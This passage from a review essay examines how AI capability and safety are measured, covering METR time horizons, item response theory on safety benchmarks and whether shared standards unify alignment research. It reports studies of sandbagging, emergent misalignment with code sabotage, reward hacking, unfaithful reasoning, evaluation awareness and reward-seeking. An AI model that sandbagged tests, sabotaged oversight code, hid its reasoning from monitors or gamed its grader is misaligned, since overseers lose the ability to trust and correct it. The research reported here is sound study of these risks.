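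Because there were so few long tasks, the result depended heavily on choices that should not matter much. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. The shape of the fitted curve also implies that a capable model almost never fails on tasks of a few minutes. Opus 4.6 failed some of them, which flattened the curve and made it cross 50 per cent at a longer task length. When METR replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

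In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. The scale did not extend far enough to measure the model, and extending it requires harder tasks.

In November, METR published a new task set with far longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. METR also added work that needs judgement, where the models did worse. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful, according to Newsroom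 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none of the variations tested moved the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the factor cancels when a later horizon is divided by an earlier one. For the same reason, telegraph engineers could use inaccurate coils to locate a fault. The factor would not cancel if METR had given its harder tasks to faster people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

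### Whether equal steps are equal

People often use these scales to judge whether progress is speeding up. For that, the scale must not only rank systems correctly but also have equal intervals. A step from 150 to 160 must represent the same amount of improvement as a step from 160 to 170, just as one degree Celsius is the same temperature difference anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Joel Michell earlier made the same objection to intelligence tests.

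The mathematics supports Lewis. Anyone can replace θ and *b* with e^θ and e^*b*, rewrite the formula to match, and get the same predictions for every test. Abilities of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so two equal steps become steps of 4.7 and 12.7. Test results alone cannot show which version has the true step sizes. METR's hours and their logarithms are related in the same way.

The time humans take to complete a task is measured in standard units, but it is an uneven scale for difficulty, much as the expansion of alcohol is for temperature. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes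 to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

These doubts affect a result that people have taken very seriously. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, partly by using AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since that month as before. If points near the top of the scale are easier to gain, some of the measured acceleration comes from the scale. METR treated the cause as uncertain, and it had other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

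Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figure against the public index. Both use the same method, but Anthropic's version relies mainly on private benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, an online summary, too few results link these to the public benchmarks for anyone to compare the two sets of scores directly.

### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

Capability scales depend on the assumption that one number can describe a model reasonably well. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested that assumption for safety in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). Two of the four authors work at AISI. The team ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks totaling 5,255 items and estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. "Ability" here means only a tendency to give the answer the benchmark rewards.

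They then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. If pupils who do well in French also do well in German, for instance, one skill with languages may explain both marks. They used the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variation between models, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. They settled on three:

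| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks judge answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | AI language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring programs |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Searches for set phrases |

The first factor is the most convincing. Models that refused more of HarmBench's harmful requests also refused more of SORRY-Bench's, with a correlation of 0.89. The same models did worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness had almost no relation to strictness.

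The other two factors are less certain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their data cannot settle whether there are two dimensions or three, and that the factor names are summaries, not validated traits. The right-hand column of the table also shows that the three groups of benchmarks coincide with three kinds of judge, so some of what looks like a trait of the models may reflect how the judges score. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, so its placement under truthfulness is odd. Rescoring all the answers with a single judge would show how much of the pattern remains.

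A single safety score can mislead even when it combines only two factors. A strict model might score 90 per cent on each of two tests of refusing harmful requests and 40 per cent on a test of answering harmless ones, while a more lenient model scores 70, 70 and 80. Both average 73 per cent, although users with different needs would strongly prefer different models. Adding a third test of refusing harmful requests, with similar results, would put the strict model ahead even though neither model had changed.

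Reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging makes the three refusal benchmarks agree. A sample of 25 well-chosen items then reproduces the models' ranking with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.79 before. But the resulting scale measures strictness, and a higher score is not always better. Turning it into an alignment score requires deciding how many wrongly refused questions are as bad as one harmful answer, a value judgment that factor analysis cannot supply. The eight benchmarks also do not test whether a model would deceive its developer or sabotage its work, so a full account of alignment might need more factors.

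### Shorter tests and changed models

The same study also used the theory to shorten tests. An item is most informative when the model's chance of passing it, *p*, is 50 per cent. Its information is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), which for *a* = 1 is 0.25 when *p* is 50 per cent and less than 0.05 when *p* is 95 per cent. A computer can therefore use the answers so far to choose the next item. About ten items chosen in this way, 97 to 99 per cent fewer than in the full test, estimated a model's score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34 per cent less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrinks as the tests get longer, and at 50 items random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

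Ten items can be enough to reproduce a model's score on a benchmark such as HarmBench, but if the full benchmark is a poor guide to how the model behaves with real users, the short version is too.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also looked for sandbagging, which usually means deliberately underperforming on a test. They told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, which made the models seem safer than they were. Some did this only for one category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. These models failed items that were easy for their overall level and passed harder ones, and a statistical check for this pattern caught at least 90 per cent of them. It also flagged 10 per cent of honest models, a rate the researchers had chosen in advance.

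Models that were cautious about everything mostly passed this check because they looked like ordinary strict models. Comparing their results with their own earlier ones caught 84 per cent of them. The sandbagging in all these tests was naive and done on instruction. A model that had learned to hide its behaviour and could vary its answers more cleverly might well escape detection.

Comparing answers item by item can also reveal that a company has changed a model without changing its name. The researchers collected answers again from 16 online services and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them. After two months, one service's scores had changed on 33.6 per cent of the TruthfulQA items, compared with the roughly 2 per cent expected from ordinary variation. An outsider can run this check without access to the model's weights if someone kept the old answers.

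### Joint tests and shared software

Governments have also tried to agree on how to test AI. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The members began with joint tests. In the first, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Later exercises tested models in ten languages and then tested AI agents, including their cybersecurity skills. These exercises resemble the 1910 meeting at which four national laboratories compared their coils.

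Members met again in San Diego in late 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points they agreed on. Evaluators should state what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, read transcripts to catch mistakes, and report uncertainty. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili. The members did not agree on how flexible a template for reports should be, or on how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it.

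These are sensible rules about method (*normes*). None of them specifies a benchmark, a judge or a reference model that every institute should use, so two institutes could follow all eight and still publish scores that aren't comparable. Britain, which coordinates the network in 2026, planned to turn the rules into more detailed guidance.

Shared software has gone further in practice. Inspect, a free program from AISI, runs evaluations from files that contain the test items, the steps for running the model and the scoring rule, so another laboratory can run the same test. METR switched to it in January 2026 from its own program, Vivaria, and ran five models on its original tasks with both. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. The margins of error were wide, but GPT-4o and o3 scored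 significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. On the enlarged set of tasks, METR tested three models with both programs, and each model's horizon was nearly the same with either one.

When two laboratories both use Inspect, their results have one fewer reason to differ. The laboratories may still choose different judges, because whoever writes a test in Inspect also chooses its scoring rule.

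## Whether missing standards are what keeps alignment findings apart

Some researchers want the field to go beyond shared test software and agree on metrics and judges as well. The argument is that alignment findings are scattered and nobody can compare them because the measurements differ, and that comparable measurements came before unified findings in other sciences, so alignment researchers should standardise now. Different people have made different parts of this argument, and some parts are much stronger than others.

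### The premises

The first premise is that alignment findings are scattered. The best evidence is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The reviewers went through a year of papers and posts and produced what they call a list of lists, with about 800 links. But some of this variety is harmless. Researchers working on "unlearning" try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, while those working on "control" try to get useful work from a model that may be acting against its operators. Their results don't need to fit one account. Scattering is a problem when people study the same thing and their results still have no bearing on one another.

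Solanke accepts the second premise, writing that the reuse of metric names "routinely creates false comparability". The mismatched safety scores and refusal rates in the catalogue support this. But the claim is about benchmark scores, and much alignment research uses experiments that compare a model with an altered copy of itself.

Bruce Hunt holds a version of the third premise. He thinks electricians could hardly carry precise knowledge from place to place before they shared standards. This is more true of numerical results than of laws. Electricians had Ohm's law before they shared standards, chemists used Avogadro's hypothesis to settle their atomic weights, and Kuhn thought that theory normally came before measurement.

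Solanke concludes by proposing that every new benchmark come with an entry in a standard registry, stating exactly what each metric means, who or what judges the answers, how the scores are combined and where the definition differs from the usual one. The request is modest, but it is unlikely to do much to unify alignment findings if something other than measurement is keeping them apart. One way to find out is to look at alignment findings that have been successfully unified.

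### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, about a model that misbehaved in many areas after being trained on one narrow task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model other questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. Some of its answers recommended crimes or said that AI should enslave humans.

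A separate copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, with the coherence threshold excluding gibberish. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. On a longer list that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent. The effect therefore appeared on both sets of questions, but its size depended heavily on which set was used.

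Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same faulty code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. That model did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was identical, it could not alone have caused the misalignment, which presumably depended on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

The team released its training data, questions and judging instructions, and found a weaker version of the effect in open models. Four months later Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues used the same eight questions and the same cut-offs in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). When an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was trained on the insecure code, only about 6 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and a third were incoherent. When Qwen models were trained on bad medical advice, risky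 financial advice or dangerous sports tips, up to 40 per cent of their answers were misaligned and 99 per cent were coherent. The effect also appeared in a model with half a billion parameters, which is small enough for almost any laboratory to study.

Explanations followed quickly. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's internal activity into separate features and found one that was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found something similar in Qwen. They took a single direction from the activity of one misaligned model and removed it from models trained on different bad advice, whose misalignment also fell sharply. In later work they trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise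 changes in its other behaviour because training otherwise led more easily to a model that was bad in general.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic got a related result without any fine-tuning on bad advice. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the answers that earn reward become more likely. It then began to misbehave in other settings. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the code in 12 per cent of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. This remedy uses the same idea as the security class example. Arb Research lists the method as "inoculation prompting", with separate papers on it by Tan and colleagues and by Nevan Wichers and colleagues.

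These results are unified in the sense used here because work from at least four groups supports, or could have contradicted, the same account. On this account, narrow bad training strengthens a general character already available to the model. The account may still be wrong or incomplete.

The shared materials helped. Turner and colleagues could say that their data produced a stronger and cleaner effect only because the questions and the judge had stayed the same, and nobody could have removed a direction from GPT-4o's activations without access to its weights. But the agreement between the findings did not depend on shared materials. Wang's team used a wider set of questions and its own grading, MacDiarmid's team measured sabotage, and both reached conclusions that supported the earlier ones.

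One reason is that the effect was large, and even a rough judge will detect a rise from zero to 20 per cent. Each group also compared a model before and after training, which partly cancels the judge's flaws. The recipe was as easy to follow as the one for a Daniell cell, so other people could produce the phenomenon themselves instead of relying on a reported number. All this fits the mild version of the precondition claim.

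### Reasoning that does or does not match the answer

Research on the faithfulness of written reasoning has been more difficult. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer, and researchers have to turn that idea into something they can count.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models the kind of hints that Young later used, such as a professor's opinion. They counted how often the reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

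Iván Arcuschin and colleagues used no hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. A model that repeatedly answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, is probably making up reasons for an answer it already favoured. The two models that appear in both studies did as follows:

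| What counts as unfaithful | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioning a hint that changed the answer | 75% | 61% |
| Contradictory answers to a reversed pair of questions | 0.04% | 0.37% |

Part of the gap comes from the denominators. The hint study counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer, while the other study counts every pair of questions. If hints changed one answer in five, 75 per cent of those cases would be 15 per cent of all questions, which is still hundreds of times more than 0.04 per cent. The order of the models also reverses between the studies, and changing the denominator within the second study would not fix that. The hint study measures how often models fail to mention an outside influence, while the second measures inconsistency when there is no outside influence.

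Later tests measured more quantities. Young's judges, for example, distinguished between mentioning a hint and depending on it. CoT-Control, a benchmark that Solanke describes, tests whether a model can shape its reasoning when told to. A model that could do this well might hide its plans, but models still seem to be poor at it.

A common judge would not reconcile these numbers, but a distinction that Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew in 2025 may do more. They separated tasks a model could do without writing anything, where its written reasoning is optional, from tasks too hard to do without written steps, where the steps have to contain the work. When the team made the hidden task hard enough, the models had great difficulty keeping it out of their reasoning. This explains how a model can fail to mention a professor's opinion, which takes no working out, and still be fairly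 easy to monitor when it plans something complicated. The distinction gives no numbers, but it relates two of the quantities, much as Avogadro's hypothesis related the weight of a molecule to the weight of an atom.

### A theory of why traits spread

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues on 3 December 2026, is a more mathematical attempt to connect findings. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, produced the paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

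The Trait Selection Decomposition framework describes how common a trait is at each point in reinforcement learning and divides the changes among the training pressures that cause them.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out a similar theory at about the same time, and their version shows how the mathematics works. Give every answer a score *s* for some trait, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it does not. Let ω be the number of times more likely the answer is after a training step than before. The change in the average score is then

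Δ(average *s*) = Cov(ω, *s*)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two things rise and fall together. Suppose a model flatters in 20 per cent of its answers and a training step makes each flattering answer 1.2 times as likely. The new rate is 24 per cent, and the covariance is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. The biologist George Price published the same equation in 1970 for traits under natural selection. It has a second term for cases in which the score of a given answer changes, which is zero for any trait that one can read off the answer's text.

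A trait can therefore spread even if nobody rewards it, as long as it tends to occur in answers that earn reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, which was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong suggestion.

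The equation tracked this rise closely. But the equation is an identity that holds for any change in probabilities, whatever the cause, so the match mainly shows that the sampling was good enough. Soubki and colleagues also propose the process as a mechanism for emergent misalignment, but the arithmetic experiment does not test that proposal.

A forecast of what training will do has to start from measurements made before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation for such a forecast, in which the log-odds of a behaviour, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its share of the answers, rise at a rate that depends on how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives. If this advantage stays constant, a behaviour that starts at 1 per cent takes about 3.3 times as long to reach 50 per cent as one that starts at 20 per cent, because its log-odds have to climb 4.6 units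 instead of 1.4. The developers fitted the speed of learning on a single run. The matching equation for reward then predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, and the equation for behaviours predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards. For example, in 10,000 attempts at one task, a trick that works only on that task can earn reward 10,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick can earn reward only 100 times, while a strategy that works on every task can still earn it 10,000 times. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, variety had the same effect and could make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking.

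Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often followed the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The results may differ because Olmo 3's training run was smaller or less varied, which would fit the theory, or the Olmo result may count against the original finding. To decide between these explanations, researchers need a measure of how varied a training run is, and they have not agreed on one.

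None of this work needed common metrics first. The covariance can use whatever scale the trait is scored on, so one group can study flattery and another cheating with the same equation. Van der Weij and colleagues hope that quantitative measurement will provide "common ground" for testing arguments that have so far been qualitative. If the theory succeeds, it will show which quantities to standardise, including variety of training. Standards would then follow theory, as the inverted version predicts. Other groups have had only days to test the theory.

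### Other reasons why findings stay apart

The field may lack the right concepts. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that good science often requires good concepts and that the current language for describing models is holding alignment research back. He suggests describing models through "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that influence its behavior, because training directly strengthens or weakens them. His view carries some weight because he led the original work on emergent misalignment, where progress depended more on a good question than on a good measurement scale. "Alignment" is also difficult to measure as a concept. A model that follows its developer's rule against a user's wishes is aligned with the developer but not the user, and a better judge would not settle which should count.

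Secrecy is another obstacle. Arb Research used only public information and says its review is off by an unknown amount as a result. In the dispute about reward-seeking, outsiders could not simply repeat the experiment on o3, even with agreed metrics, because OpenAI has not released the versions that Højmark's team used. Anyone can check the Olmo result, because vigji published the code, the training texts and every output.

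Models also change quickly. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that Apollo Research now puts evaluations second to a "science of scheming", the study of how and why models come to pursue hidden aims, because evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Most people no longer use GPT-4o, so a measurement of it has dated in a way that an 1862 measurement of copper has not. Emergent misalignment outlasted the models in which people first saw it because it is a regularity in how training works, but the 20 per cent figure did not outlast them.

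The obstacle with the least precedent in physics is that models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Recognising a test also affects behaviour. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model often said in its reasoning that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

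Suppose two models would each misbehave in 10 per cent of real cases, but neither ever misbehaves when it recognises a test. If the first recognises no tests and the second recognises 80 per cent of them, their measured rates are 10 and 2 per cent. Both rates accurately describe what happened in the test. A resistance coil can also give misleading results, since the current warms the wire and raises its resistance, but the warming follows a known law and is the same whether or not anyone is taking a reading. A common benchmark may make the problem with models worse, because a famous set of questions is easier to recognise.

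### The case against early standards

If everyone judges a model by one benchmark, its developer has a reason to train for that benchmark. The score can then rise without any change in the trait it is meant to measure. In the small training run that Google revisited for its Gemini 4 Argon report, pressure on the model's written reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less but did not make it take fewer of them.

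Optimising for a benchmark can produce real improvement, at least for failures that people already know how to describe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods that raised a model's scores on publicly available safety benchmarks for ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Confirming that the improvement was real required other tests, which is a reason not to let one benchmark replace the rest.

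A standard can also fix a wrong concept in place. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 citations but was never published beyond a preprint, which Solanke takes as a sign of how fast the field builds on unreviewed work. Research on emergent misalignment shows the danger more clearly. When MacDiarmid's team gave their cheating model ordinary safety training based on conversations, it behaved well in conversational tests but kept misbehaving in agentic tasks. That model would have passed if the field had adopted chat questions as its official measure of misalignment in 2025.

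Supporters of early standards can reply that a wrong standard is better than none because people can correct it. The British Association's coil was more than 1 per cent off, and a single correction factor later fixed every result that relied on it. The reply holds for errors of that kind. If a judge turns out to be too lenient, researchers who kept the answers can score them again. If they kept an open model as a reference, they can run a new test on it alongside the old one.

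Solanke's registry would make such repairs easier, with little risk of locking the field into one definition, since two groups with different ideas of safety could both register theirs. A single official alignment score would be much harder to repair. Rayleigh could correct the ohm because the coil and the unit were both measures of resistance, but nobody can convert a record of polite answers to eight questions into the rate at which a model sabotages code, because these are measures of different behaviors.
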